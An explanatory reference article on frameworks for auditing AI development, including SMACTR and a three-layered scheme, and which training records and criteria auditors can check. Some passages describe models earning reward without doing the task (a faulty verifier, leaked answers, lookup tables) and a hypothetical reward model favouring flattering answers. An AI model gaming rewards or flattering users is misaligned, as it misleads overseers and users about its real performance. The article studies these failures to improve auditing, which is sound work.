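# Frameworks for auditing AI across its development, and what they let an auditor check about training

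## What is an audit of AI development, and when is a criterion checkable?

An audit of AI development is an independent examination of how a company builds an AI system, and of the system that results. The auditor compares what people did with what a rule required of them, as accountants do when they check a firm's books and inspectors do when they check aircraft and medical devices. AI auditing is much newer than these practices. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) traces the field to a 2014 article, *Auditing Algorithms*, by Sandvig and colleagues. Much of the early work concerned particular applications, such as recruitment software or online search. Since 2020, researchers have also proposed audits that follow a system while its developers are still building it. For the general-purpose models behind chatbots, these audits examine training, the long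 automatic process by which a model acquires its abilities from data. What an auditor can establish about training depends on access, and on whether there is a written requirement definite enough to check against the evidence.

### The parts of an audit

The usual vocabulary for audits comes from *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. The auditor conducts the audit, and the auditee is the organisation, or the part of it, being audited. The audit criteria are the requirements with which the auditor compares the evidence, such as company policies, laws, contracts and industry standards. Evidence is records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and verifiable. The comparison yields a finding of conformity or nonconformity. Suppose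 a developer's policy requires two engineers to approve every large training run. The policy is the criterion, and the approval log is evidence. If the auditor discovers a large run that only one engineer approved, the finding is nonconformity.

In an older definition from software engineering, an audit is "an independent evaluation of conformance" of software products and processes to regulations, standards, plans, procedures and the like. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) quotes this definition from a standard of the IEEE, the professional association of electrical and electronics engineers. The IEEE's standard on software reviews and audits, number 1028 (IEEE, 2008), is a manual of procedure, which the IEEE moved to inactive status in November 2019. It contains no requirements for the software itself. The IEEE compares a review to a subroutine in a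 computer program, where a "caller" supplies the requirements as inputs and receives the results to act on. An organisation can therefore follow the procedure exactly without having any requirements worth checking against.

Mökander and colleagues define auditing more loosely, as a systematic and independent process of obtaining and evaluating evidence about an entity's actions or properties and telling the relevant people the result. The entity can be an AI system, an organisation, a process or some combination. Their definition does not mention criteria, and some of the audits they have in mind begin without any. From here on, *audit* means a systematic, independent process in which an auditor gathers evidence about an organisation, process or system, judges that evidence against criteria, and reports the result to those who need it.

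Much of what is called an audit falls short of this. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on audits of system integration in AI, identified more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over half of the documents specified no auditor role, and the reviewers concluded that these exercises resemble evaluations more than formal audits. An audit measures something, as an evaluation does, but it also needs an independent person and a requirement that the measured thing can fail to meet.

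### Kinds of audit

An internal audit is one that an organisation conducts on itself, or that someone conducts on its behalf. In the professional model, internal auditors report to the board, not to the managers whose work they examine. External audits include those by customers and other interested parties, and by independent bodies such as certifiers and government agencies. Raji and colleagues wrote in 2020 that external auditors could access only a model's outputs, for example through an API, and not its training data or intermediate versions, which were often trade secrets. Internal auditors can see all of this, but Mökander and colleagues warn that they may collude with the people they audit, and that managers may ignore recommendations that threaten the business. So the auditors who can see the most of training are also the least independent. This is a result of custom and contract,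 though, and an outsider given full access could examine whatever an employee can. Mökander and colleagues use a scale of access from Koshiyama and colleagues, which runs from public information, through the model itself, to everything the developer has, including training data.

Audits also differ in the question they start from. In a compliance audit, the auditor compares the auditee's actions or properties with predefined standards or regulations. In a risk audit, the auditor asks open-ended questions about how a system works and what might go wrong. Mökander and colleagues argued in 2023 that compliance audits alone could not give adequate assurance about language models, because the standards did not yet exist and the models had too many uses for any one sector's norms to fit. This is a fair argument for risk audits, which can find dangers that no one writing the rules foresaw. But the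 results of risk audits are harder to compare, because two careful auditors may list different risks without either having made a mistake.

A process audit examines how people did the work, and a performance audit examines what the work produced. Terms vary between authors. Mökander and colleagues distinguish process-oriented from impact-oriented auditing, and governance audits (of the organisation) from technology audits (of the system). *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for the technology-oriented kind and calls the combination of both "assurance". Training fits awkwardly into any of these pairs because it is a technical process. A governance auditor can review roles, incentives and quality management without opening a dataset, and a technology auditor can query the finished model without examining how it came to behave as it does.

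Process audits can check two things about a control, meaning a measure that the company relies on to manage a risk. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), internal auditors ask whether the control's design is sound, and separately whether it operates in practice. For example, a rule that every new data source needs a safety review might be well designed but widely ignored.

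Finally, audits differ in timing. Audits before release (*ex ante*) can prevent some harms, while audits after release (*ex post*) can catch problems that appear only in use. An auditor may examine a system once or monitor it continuously, and Mökander and colleagues argue that language models need at least some continuous auditing after release. An audit before release may still come after training. An auditor who arrives a week before launch has only the finished model and whatever evidence the developer kept of how it was made.

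### How developers make a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides development into stages but cautions that they overlap and repeat in practice. Each stage tends to produce its own records, though developers differ in which records they keep and for how long.

AI development begins with data. Developers collect text and other material, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates, adjust the balance of topics and sources, and filter out harmful content, sometimes including documents that contain dangerous knowledge. This work produces lists of sources and licences, the filtering code with its settings, counts of what each filter removed, and the dataset itself.

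The next stage is pre-training, the first and usually the largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Over weeks or months, a training program running on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The records are configuration files that set the data mixture and the objective; logs of prediction error, interruptions and restarts; and checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at one moment in training.

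Everything after that is called post-training. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on smaller, chosen sets of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. The example sets remain as evidence, along with the instructions given to the people who wrote them or, if another model generated the examples, its prompts.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and a scoring mechanism rewards or penalises them. When the scores should reflect human preferences, developers commonly train a separate reward model on people's ratings to predict which answer they would prefer. For mathematics and programming, an automatic grader can compare the answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. Reinforcement learning leaves behind the ratings, the reward model, the grader's code, the set of tasks, and logs of the rewards over the run. An auditor has good reason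 to want these, because the rewards determine what the training pushed the model towards, whatever the company's stated policy. They have also become more important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. A criterion that covers only the pre-training corpus therefore misses a growing share of what shapes a model.

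Developers also evaluate the model during development, alternating post-training with tests until it meets their specification. This produces test questions, scripts and scores, including the scores of failed versions if the developers kept them.

The developers then combine the model with other components, such as content filters and a chat interface, and release it to the public or to customers, or use it inside the company. Internal use can come before any public release, which is another reason "before release" is an unreliable description of when an audit took place. The records of this stage are risk assessments, minutes of the release decision, and documents for users. A model card is a short document that states a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A datasheet is the corresponding document for a dataset, and states why and how its makers collected the data, what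 it contains and which uses suit it. Both are the developer's own account, so an auditor can use them as evidence but also needs to check their claims.

After release, developers monitor the model through user feedback, usage data and incident reports, and they update it, often by further fine-tuning. An audit finding about one version may therefore not hold for the next.

Raji and colleagues describe the design history file that makers of medical devices keep. At every stage of development, the maker must document the design's inputs and outputs, its review, verification and validation, and any changes. US federal law requires the process to be open to audit. Outsiders know much less about how language models are developed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some developers are very open, but finds that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how companies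 develop most advanced models.

### What makes a criterion checkable

Records are useful to an auditor only if there is a criterion to compare them with. One purpose of ISO's principles of auditing is that auditors working independently should reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. They cannot do this if the criterion is vague. A checkable criterion therefore specifies what is being checked, what counts as passing and what evidence is needed, so that two competent auditors would reach the same finding.

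The rule "harmful documents were filtered from the training corpus" fails on all three counts. The object is unclear, because a developer has a pre-training corpus, several fine-tuning sets and perhaps older versions of each. The rule has no pass condition, because "filtered" could mean that a filter ran or that no harmful document remains. It also doesn't specify what the auditor should examine. A checkable version might read: "In the dataset that the final pre-training run read, at most one document in 100,000 meets the attached definition of harmful, as judged by two trained readers from a random sample of a stated size." People could still dispute the number or the definition. Mökander and colleagues point out that people disagree about what counts as disinformation or hate speech. A checkable criterion can also be a bad one, since a developer could define "harmful" so narrowly that nearly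 any corpus would pass.

The pass condition is important but easy to leave out. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) notes that audit results are difficult to compare when the measures, test conditions or acceptance rules differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) reported that no set of criteria was universally accepted or detailed enough for auditing frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

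The filtering rule is a training criterion because it concerns how a model was made, including its data, objectives, rewards, training runs and the decisions about them. A behaviour criterion concerns what a finished or deployed model does when somebody tests or uses it. Each training criterion calls for one of four kinds of check. The classification and its names are original to this reference. The filtering rule can illustrate all four kinds, using invented figures.

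In a record check, the auditor confirms that a required document or log exists and is complete. For example, a filtering report passes if it is dated, signed and fully filled in, even if the engineers ran the filter on last year's dataset or never ran it.

A procedure check establishes that somebody carried out a stated step as the rule requires. Here the auditor compares the filter's version and settings with those in the rule, reads the computing logs, and perhaps reruns the code on part of the raw data to see whether it removes the same documents. But a filter can be run correctly and still miss harmful documents. Suppose the raw corpus holds a billion documents, of which 100,000 are harmful, and the filter misses one harmful document in twenty. Then 5,000 harmful documents remain even though the engineers followed the rule.

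An artefact check tests whether something used or produced in training, such as a dataset, reward model or checkpoint, has a stated property. The auditor now examines the filtered corpus itself. Only about one document in 200,000 is still harmful, so a sample of a few thousand would probably contain none. The auditor also needs proof that this corpus is the one used in training, not a cleaner copy of it.

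Even if the corpus is clean, filtering it may not have achieved its purpose, which was presumably to keep the model from having some dangerous knowledge. The model might still piece that knowledge together from harmless textbooks, or acquire it later from an unfiltered fine-tuning set. An effect check establishes that a training step caused the intended change in the model. To do this, the auditor needs to compare a model trained on the filtered corpus with one trained on the unfiltered corpus, with everything else the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a developer is unlikely to train one twice for an audit. The comparison would have to use smaller models, and someone would have to argue that the result carries over to the large one.

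Testing the finished model does not replace that comparison. If the model declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have learnt during fine-tuning to refuse despite having it. In either case it would meet a behaviour criterion, even if the filter had contributed nothing.

Passing a later check also does not show that an earlier one would have been passed. A corpus can be free of harmful documents because its sources were clean, even though the engineers skipped the filter that the rule required. Skipping the filter is still a nonconformity if the developer plans to rely on the same procedure for the next corpus, whose sources are less clean.

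## What does the end-to-end internal audit framework of 2020 check?

In January 2020, at a conference in Barcelona, Raji and colleagues presented a procedure for companies to audit their own AI products, from the first proposal to the decision to launch. It is called SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, and Raji was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, whose partners include Google. The paper's examples are a smile detector and a risk-scoring tool, which do much narrower jobs than a language model.

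### Why the auditors are insiders

Raji and colleagues define accountability as being answerable for a system, its behaviour and its potential effects. An algorithm cannot be accountable, so the duty falls on the organisation behind it. The accountability gap they describe arises because engineers struggle to foresee before launch how their product might cause harm, and may be unable to trace a problem to its source afterwards. External audits had already exposed serious faults, including one that found facial analysis systems had far higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. But these audits usually took place after launch, when the product had already affected its users.

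Employees can look at training data and intermediate models while there is still time to change them. They can work with the product team to find out why a system performs badly for some group of people. They can also recommend changes to how the company develops software in general, or advise it to abandon a product. Raji and colleagues expected the work to be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and thought slowing down was critical as companies used algorithms in riskier settings.

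An AI system can pass every engineering test in ordinary quality assurance and still treat people unfairly, just as a power station can generate electricity reliably while polluting the air. An audit for such harms needs its own criteria, and in 2020 there was no agreed set. At least 63 initiatives had published principles for AI, which critics called vague. Raji and colleagues knew of this criticism, but proposed that auditors use the company's declared principles until more formal standards existed. That choice determines most of what an auditor can and cannot check under SMACTR.

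### What the framework takes from aviation, medicine and finance

Raji and colleagues took three tools from aerospace. The simplest is the checklist. They advise against yes/no questions because these encourage people to tick boxes. They prefer to ask engineers to describe how they assessed a risk. Another tool is traceability, which means keeping track of how each requirement of a product relates to its source and to the design. They concede that this is difficult in AI, where people often cannot say where a large dataset came from or what a model's parameters mean, let alone connect either to a requirement.

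The third tool is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a methodical search for the ways in which a design could fail. The team first collects known problems from published research, technical documents and interviews with the designers. It then lists the possible failures and their effects, and looks for ways to prevent them. For example, if a photo booth takes a picture when the customer smiles, the detector might miss a slight smile. Some customers would then get no picture, which a manual button would prevent. Engineers had used FMEA for aircraft, chemicals and medical devices, but Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of it for ethical risks in large-scale AI products.

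SMACTR takes the idea of intended use from medical regulation. An algorithm that identifies tumours needs much stricter control than one that identifies cats, even if the two are nearly the same. The design history file also comes from medical regulation, and became the "algorithmic design history file" in SMACTR.

The history of financial auditing suggests that AI auditors need direct access to the systems they audit. When companies automated their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept to manual procedures and worked "around the computer", much as someone does who audits an AI system only by sending it questions. After a large fraud at the Equity Funding Corporation in the 1970s, and a new US law against corrupt practices, companies built more controls into their accounting systems, and auditors increasingly had to examine those systems directly. Internal auditors in finance now typically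 have unrestricted access to records and people.

Aviation also has a numerical safety standard, which SMACTR lacks. The accepted maximum for a critical aerospace system is one failure in a billion hours of use. Engineers may argue about how to show that a system meets this limit, but they know what the limit is. Raji and colleagues cite the figure approvingly and give no equivalent for AI.

### Two products, from scoping to decision

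To show how the stages work, Raji and colleagues invented Company X, a large consulting firm that builds AI systems for clients. The firm has five principles: transparency; justice, fairness and non-discrimination; safety and non-maleficence; responsibility and accountability; and privacy. One of its two clients, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants a smile detector to trigger the cameras in its photo booths. The other wants a tool to screen for child abuse, similar to real tools that researchers had studied at length.

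In the scoping stage, the product team supplies a requirements document and confirms which principles apply. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which considers how the system might affect things like people's health, rights and communities. The auditors barely examine the system itself at this stage. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. For the photo booth, the worst harms the reviewers foresee are inconvenience and the exclusion of some customers. For the screening tool, a bad model could contribute to a child's death or the needless separation of a family.

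Mapping comes next. The auditors draw up a stakeholder map and contact list, and review whatever design history exists. They interview engineers and others, and keep the transcripts or write a report of what they learnt. They do the interviews because many separate decisions, such as the choice of a dataset, can each look sensible to the person who makes them and still combine badly. The stage also produces a map of the development process and an overview of the engineering system, and work on the FMEA begins.

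At Company X, the early analysis shows that the smile detector may fail people with autism, or people from cultures with different norms about smiling in photographs. For the screening tool, the auditors consider both false alarms, which overwhelm the staff and may break up families that could have recovered, and missed cases, which may leave a child injured or dead. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Raji and colleagues say choosing between them is a question of values, so an auditor cannot settle it without a statement of the company's values.

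During artifact collection, the product and engineering teams hand over model cards, datasheets, design documents and system diagrams. The auditors supply a checklist of the documents that should exist. If some are missing, the auditors can sometimes require the team to write them late, or can write them themselves. For the photo booth, they have a model card for the detector and a datasheet on CelebA, the public collection of celebrity faces on which it was to be trained.

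The auditors do most of their work with the system in the testing stage. In adversarial testing, they use the FMEA to choose inputs likely to make the system fail. They try to confuse the smile detector with altered images, and run the screening tool on varied profiles to see whether it has learnt to associate abuse with race or poverty. They then draw up an ethical risk analysis chart, which rates each risk as high, mid or low by likelihood and severity. Both products raise privacy concerns, since one handles faces and the other data about children. The smile detector also works less well for some underrepresented groups.

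In the reflection stage, the auditors compare these results with the principles and complete the risk analysis and FMEA. They and the engineers may write a plan to reduce the risks. The algorithmic design history file contains the documents from all the stages, and the auditors summarise it in a report. For the photo booth, Company X could retrain the detector on more diverse faces, turn the automatic trigger off by default, ask for customers' permission and explain how it stores their pictures. It could then approve the project. The screening tool might be delayed or cancelled, pending further inquiry into whether such a tool is ethical and whether the team could make it safe enough.

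These decisions are sensible, but another auditor might not make the same ones. The paper's supplementary templates cover only the photo booth and leave out the experimental results, interview transcripts, design history file and summary report. A reader therefore sees the forms an auditor would fill in, but no example of how evidence leads to a finding.

### What the auditor can establish

The checklist supports a record check, though Raji and colleagues also describe it as an evaluation of whether the team took the appropriate actions during development. A model card can exist even if the team wrote it in an afternoon just before the audit. To find out whether the team did the work, the auditor would have to compare the card with computing logs, dated drafts or the engineers' memories. The interviews help with this, but if the auditors wrote the missing documents themselves, those documents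 record only what people told them afterwards.

The history file is more useful because it should let someone reconstruct the main decisions and events in the product's development. Suppose Company X required an ethical review before any training on real data. If the file had dated entries for both, an auditor could carry out a procedure check and report a clear breach if training came first. SMACTR leaves such rules to the company, and without them the auditor can reconstruct a decision in detail but has nothing to compare it with.

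An error in the photo booth example illustrates the difference between checking a record and checking an artefact. Raji and colleagues report that CelebA is 14.2% lighter-skinned and 85.8% darker-skinned, citing an IBM study. But that study, *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), gives the shares the other way round, as 14.2% darker and 85.8% lighter. The figures for sex and age match, so this looks like a copying error. A record check would have missed it, since the datasheet was complete. The error might also have made the imbalance worse. The proposed remedy was to add pictures of underrepresented groups, so an engineer who trusted the printed figures would have added more light-skinned faces to a collection that was already mostly light-skinned.

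An internal auditor could catch this by looking at a sample of the pictures, but the criterion would have to include a method for measuring skin tone. Merler and colleagues warn that the eight datasets they compared used different methods, so "darker" does not mean the same thing in all of them. They calculated skin colour from the pixels for their own collection of about a million faces, whereas a dermatologist had classified the faces in one of the earlier datasets. Two auditors using different methods could therefore report different shares of darker-skinned faces for the same CelebA pictures, even if both counted correctly.

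Most of the testing stage concerns behaviour. The auditors feed inputs to the system and judge its outputs, which they could do without knowing anything about its training. For the risk ratings, Raji and colleagues propose to estimate the likelihood of a failure partly from how often it occurs in adversarial tests. But testers choose inputs they expect to cause failures, so the failure rate may be far higher in testing than in use. A more inventive tester will also find a higher rate, so two competent auditors could easily give the same system different ratings.

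The larger difficulty is that the framework sets no pass mark. Suppose that the detector recognises 96% of smiles on lighter-skinned faces and 92% on darker-skinned ones. One auditor might call this a breach of the principles of justice and non-discrimination and another might call it acceptable, without either misreading the principles. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close to parity a classifier must come. They point out that safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk and suggest that people could develop similar standards in ethics, but they don't propose a number.

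Setting no numerical thresholds may have been wise in a general framework, since a photo booth and a child protection service should not have the same tolerance for error. But the framework could have required each company to set its own thresholds before testing began, because a company that has already seen the results can always choose thresholds it has met. As a behaviour criterion that an auditor could check, Company X might have decided that detection rates for any two listed groups may differ by at most two percentage points on a specified test set. A training criterion might set a minimum share for each group in the training pictures, with a stated method of classifying the pictures.

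SMACTR also has no effect check. If Company X retrains the detector on more diverse faces and the gap narrows, the cause may just be the larger number of pictures. Raji and colleagues cite earlier work which found that machine learning systems mix their data sources so thoroughly that isolating an improvement is practically impossible. For a small classifier, though, the company could train two versions that differ only in the added pictures. This would take few resources and show the auditors whether the remedy worked.

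### Models trained by reinforcement learning

A smile detector learns from a fixed collection of labelled pictures, so a good datasheet covers most of what it learns from. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own scored attempts instead. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes how developers who train a reward model on human judgements can repeatedly collect more data and improve the reward model. The dataset may not be final until training is over, and a description of it would still omit the scoring.

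Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) argue in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* that datasheets suit static collections of data, whereas a system that learns from feedback generates and changes its own data. They add that model cards do not record why the designers chose a learning algorithm, what they expected of it, or what evidence would prove them wrong. The objective can matter a great deal, since a navigation system with the same model of traffic will recommend different routes depending on whether it minimises travel time or fuel.

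Their remedy is a reward report, a document that developers keep updating as they change what a system optimises for. An earlier proposal, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), treats data, model and reward as the three basic elements of any machine learning task, and presents the reward report as a complement to the datasheet and the model card. Adding it to SMACTR's checklist would fill an obvious gap. But confirming that the report exists is still only a record check, and its writers may have misunderstood their own reward.

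An experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how this can happen. RLVR is reinforcement learning with an automatic grader, called the verifier. The researchers gave a small language model a rule for replacing each of six digits with a pair of digits. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, the input 122112 should become 122121121221. But the verifier checked only the last pair, so any answer in the right format that ended in 21 would have earned the same reward as the correct one, including answers reached by a shortcut. In such a case, the data can be faultless and the logged reward can rise steadily even if the model is getting no better at the task. An auditor who read the verifier's code would have a good chance of noticing the fault, but collecting SMACTR's standard documents would give them no particular reason to look at the code.

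Internal auditors are well placed to do this reading, and FMEA suits the purpose. For each scoring program, they could ask how a model might earn the reward without doing the task, then search the training records for signs that it did. At least one developer has done something similar. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a team of agents in 147 environments, which are sets of tasks with their own tools and scoring. Their appendix on reward hacking (earning reward in unintended ways) sets out an audit method and a threat model. It lists hacks such as using leaked reference answers, recovering solutions from the environment and relying on lookup tables. These are faults in particular training environments, and engineers can repair them there.

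Zarov and colleagues also tested the model at successive checkpoints, including in three scenarios where agents had reason to report wrongdoing to humans. The agents almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves, but their reporting declined persistently in two of the scenarios. In the third, it fell midway through training and then recovered. An auditor who tested only the finished model would have missed that temporary drop. The testing stage of SMACTR does not require tests of intermediate models, even though access to them was one of the main reasons for using internal auditors.

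Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents reported less because nothing in training rewarded reporting, but they acknowledge that their experiments do not isolate this cause. They plan to experiment with rewards for reporting in future work.

### Can a company audit itself?

All these checks depend on people whose employer wants to launch the product. The German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, considers internal audits inherently untrustworthy because a company could use them to make claims about legal or ethical standards that nobody else can verify. It also concedes, according to Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by ‘audit-washing’ practices*, that internal audits may catch problems before they affect people, whereas external audits happen afterwards.

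Raji and colleagues accept much of the objection. They acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and warn that an audit can become a way to manage the company's reputation. They reply that internal audits complement external ones, and that the documents insiders produce can give outside auditors material they would otherwise never see. They note that in aviation, pharmaceuticals and other regulated industries, internal audits are only one part of a wider system of required checks.

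This is a good answer if people outside the company can see the documents. Under SMACTR, the auditors report mainly to people inside the company, which does not have to publish the summary report or show the history file to anyone. The framework also doesn't specify how a company should decide which products to audit, so a firm could follow all five stages for its photo booths and never audit its screening tool. The other industries can rely on internal audits partly because a regulator may ask to see the records, but in 2020 most AI products had no comparable regulator.

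Raji later worked on external auditing. In November 2021 she proposed that the United States create a national incident reporting system, a board to certify and oversee auditors, and a legal right for certified outside auditors to obtain companies' data with a regulator's help, as Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* describes. The right to obtain data would remove much of the original reason for relying on insiders, but it would not guarantee auditors' independence. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), of which Raji was the lead author, cites precedents in other fields where companies compromised their auditors by selecting, paying or employing them, and where non-disclosure agreements let companies hide the findings.

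## What does the three-layered approach to auditing language models check?

SMACTR suits a company that audits its own products one at a time. In 2023, Mökander and colleagues proposed a three-layered scheme for general-purpose language models, in which outside auditors examine the company that develops a model (a governance audit), the model itself (a model audit), and the products that other firms build on it (an application audit). They based the scheme on a review of 126 documents and more than 20 interviews with researchers, auditors, developers and policymakers, and did not report trying it on a real developer.

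The three-layered approach was meant to settle what auditors should examine, when, and "according to which criteria". It is specific about what to examine and fairly specific about when. For criteria, it mostly lists qualities to measure without setting the values a model must reach.

### Why auditing each application was not enough

An auditor of recruitment software can check whether it suits its purpose, or observe how it affects people. This is harder with a language model, because one company trains it and many others adapt it for different tasks, such as checking spelling, writing code or helping with diagnosis. When the developer finishes the model, nobody knows all the ways it will be used, and most of its effects have not happened yet. It was also unsettled whether the developer or the company behind the application should be held responsible for a harm.

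Mökander and colleagues argue that auditors can work at several points in a supply chain instead of waiting to examine each application, and that some faults are easier to deal with at the source. Suppose a developer trained a model on private medical records. The auditors of a hundred applications built on it might each discover leaks, but none of the firms behind those applications could retrain the model.

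The scheme still includes application audits because some harms depend on context. An expression that is offensive in one setting may be acceptable in another, and jurisdictions differ on what counts as unjust discrimination.

### What the seven claims require

The scheme rests on seven claims about how to audit language models. One is that auditors must be external, because managers can too easily ignore internal ones. Another is that auditors must collaborate actively with the developer, which has much of the expertise and controls access. These requirements can conflict, because Mökander and colleagues want auditors to help shape the design of future models, and an auditor may later have to judge work that followed their own advice. Mökander and colleagues concede that people could reasonably doubt how independent such an audit is, but the only remedy they discuss is the choice of institution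 to run it.

Under the three-layered approach, auditors need to examine both the organisation and the technology. They need to change their technical methods substantially, because the old ones assumed a system with a specific function. They also need to test the model itself, so that its developer knows what to redesign and other firms know its limits.

The other two claims are that compliance audits alone are not enough, and that some auditing must continue after release. Mökander and colleagues therefore rely on open-ended risk audits at the governance and model layers, and put most of the compliance auditing at the application layer. This gives auditors few fixed rules to apply at the layers closest to training. The governance layer does include some compliance auditing, which checks whether the developer's documents are complete and transparent.

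### What happens at each layer

In a governance audit, the auditor examines the developer as an organisation. The auditor checks whether its management structures and quality controls can catch the risks particular to language models, and maps who is responsible for what so that people can trace a failure to somebody. The auditor also creates an audit trail, a chronological record of the model's intended purpose, design choices, training data and tests, using documents such as model cards and datasheets.

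The full report from a governance audit goes to the developer's management and directors and usually stays confidential, though parts may go to law enforcers or to firms that build on the model. The auditor can recommend changes, but only the developer can make them.

In a model audit, the auditor tests the capabilities and limits of the model without reference to any one product. Mökander and colleagues suggest measuring characteristics that matter ethically, carry over predictably to applications, and can be assessed with existing tools. They give four examples:

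- performance, or how well the model does on many kinds of task;
- robustness, or how well it copes with unexpected or hostile inputs;
- information security, or how hard it is to extract training data from the model;
- truthfulness, or how well it distinguishes the real world from merely possible ones.

A model audit produces a report on the model's properties and limitations. It can measure performance with the benchmarks GLUE, SuperGLUE and BIG-bench, robustness with AdvGLUE, and truthfulness with TruthfulQA. These benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest. Even in 2023, critics complained that models quickly matched non-expert humans on such tests, after which the scores were of little use for comparing models.

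In an application audit, the auditor first checks whether the product's purpose is legal and ethical and whether it matches the uses the model's developer intended. The auditor then assesses the product's effects on users, social groups and the environment before release, and monitors them afterwards. Mökander and colleagues want at least a summary of the results to be public. They would make governance and model audits obligatory for all developers of language models, and use application audits more selectively.

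Each layer produces information that the others use. During the governance audit, the developer has to define permitted and forbidden uses, and the model audit documents the model's weaknesses. An application auditor can then check whether the firm behind, say, a legal advice service respected those uses and accounted for those weaknesses. The application audit produces logs of what went wrong in practice, which the developer should use to redesign the model and revise its model card. Governance auditors check whether the developer has a process for using this feedback. A company could have such a process and still fix the model poorly, which someone would discover only by auditing the new model.

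### How much the auditors can see

To state how much access each layer needs, Mökander and colleagues use a scale from *Algorithm Auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven, 2022). Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards algorithm auditing*, describe its seven levels in more detail:

| Level | Name | What the auditor has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process access | Checklists and information about development, but no use of the model |
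| 2 | Model access | The ability to send the model invented inputs and see its outputs |
| 3 | Input access | Also the inputs from the training data |
| 4 | Outcome access | Also the correct outcomes for those inputs |
| 5 | Parameter control | Also the ability to change the model's parameters |
| 6 | Learning goal | Also the training procedure and objective |
| 7 | White-box | Everything the developer knows about the model, including its architecture |

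Application auditors can usually work with public information or with level 2 or 3 access. Model auditors need what Mökander and colleagues call medium-level access. This includes changing parameters and reviewing the training objective, so it corresponds roughly to levels 5 and 6. Governance auditors need level 7, which Mökander and colleagues take to include access to facilities, documents and staff.

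The scale fits language models less well than systems that learn to predict a known outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. In pre-training, the correct outcome is the next piece of the text, so anyone who has the inputs also has the outcomes, and levels 3 and 4 are nearly the same. In reinforcement learning, there may be no correct outcome to hand over. The developer's method of scoring answers matters instead, but it is part of the objective, which the auditor sees only from level 6. An auditor at level 5 could therefore have every document in the training corpus without knowing what behaviour the developer rewarded.

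Researchers also disagree about who should have full access. Koshiyama and colleagues think level 7 suits internal auditors or in-house consultants, because it may require agreements on confidentiality, data and intellectual property. Mökander and colleagues want external auditors to sign such agreements and accept the extra work. Laws have so far required less access. According to Koshiyama and colleagues, New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires level 4, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires only level 1.

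*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, 2024) uses "white-box" for access to a model's inner workings and "outside-the-box" for access to information about its training and deployment. A contract that promised white-box access in this sense could leave out the training data, so an auditor negotiating access should define the terms.

### Where training falls between the layers

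Mökander and colleagues call governance audits process-oriented, and model and application audits performance-oriented, but acknowledge that the boundaries overlap. Governance auditors may review how the developer obtained and curated its data, while model auditors may need to review the data itself because models reflect the biases in it.

For training, governance auditors mostly do a record check of the audit trail, but they could go further by checking which training techniques developers used. Mökander and colleagues mention differential privacy, in which developers limit how much any one example can influence the model and add random noise during training. An auditor with white-box access could do a procedure check by reading the training code and settings to see whether the engineers used it. But the auditor would need a rule for how much noise is enough, and the scheme does not include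 one.

Model auditors can check the training data as an artefact, judging whether a dataset is complete and consistent without knowing how anyone will use the model. Tools can estimate how well the dataset represents a population or analyse its text automatically. But examining a very large dataset takes substantial resources, and Mökander and colleagues do not say how complete or representative it has to be. They also point out that bias in the data may not lead to bias in the model. A model trained on biased text may learn to recognise bias, and developers can then use human feedback to steer it away from bias. So even a precise criterion for the data would not show whether the model is fair.

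Rewards are the largest omission. Governance and model auditors both have enough access to examine the training objective, but none of the tasks or characteristics in the scheme requires them to. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot with a reward model that scores flattering answers too highly. A governance auditor could confirm that a manager approved the reward model and that its documentation is complete. A model auditor who tests the model after pre-training would miss this flaw, because the developer has not yet used the reward model. An application auditor might notice that a health advice product agrees with its users too readily, and log the problem. At the next governance audit, the auditor would check that the developer has a way to act on such logs. All three auditors would have done their work properly without anyone having examined which answers the reward model favors.

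### The timing of the model audit

Mökander and colleagues' summary places the model audit after pre-training and before release, but their detailed plan places it after initial training and before anyone adapts the model for specific applications. They count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as adaptation.

The two descriptions mean the same thing if a developer releases a model straight after pre-training and leaves the adaptation to others. They differ when the developer does extensive post-training before release, as chatbot makers do. This difference has become more important as developers rely more on post-training.

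An auditor who tests a model straight after pre-training is testing a version that the public will never use. It may not yet have learnt to refuse dangerous requests, and it lacks many of the skills that the developer will add later. If the auditor waits until just before release, the results describe the right model but do not show which stage of training produced a fault. For example, suppose the finished model answers 70% of a set of questions truthfully. Post-training might have raised that figure from 50% or lowered it from 85%, and the developer would need a different remedy in each case.

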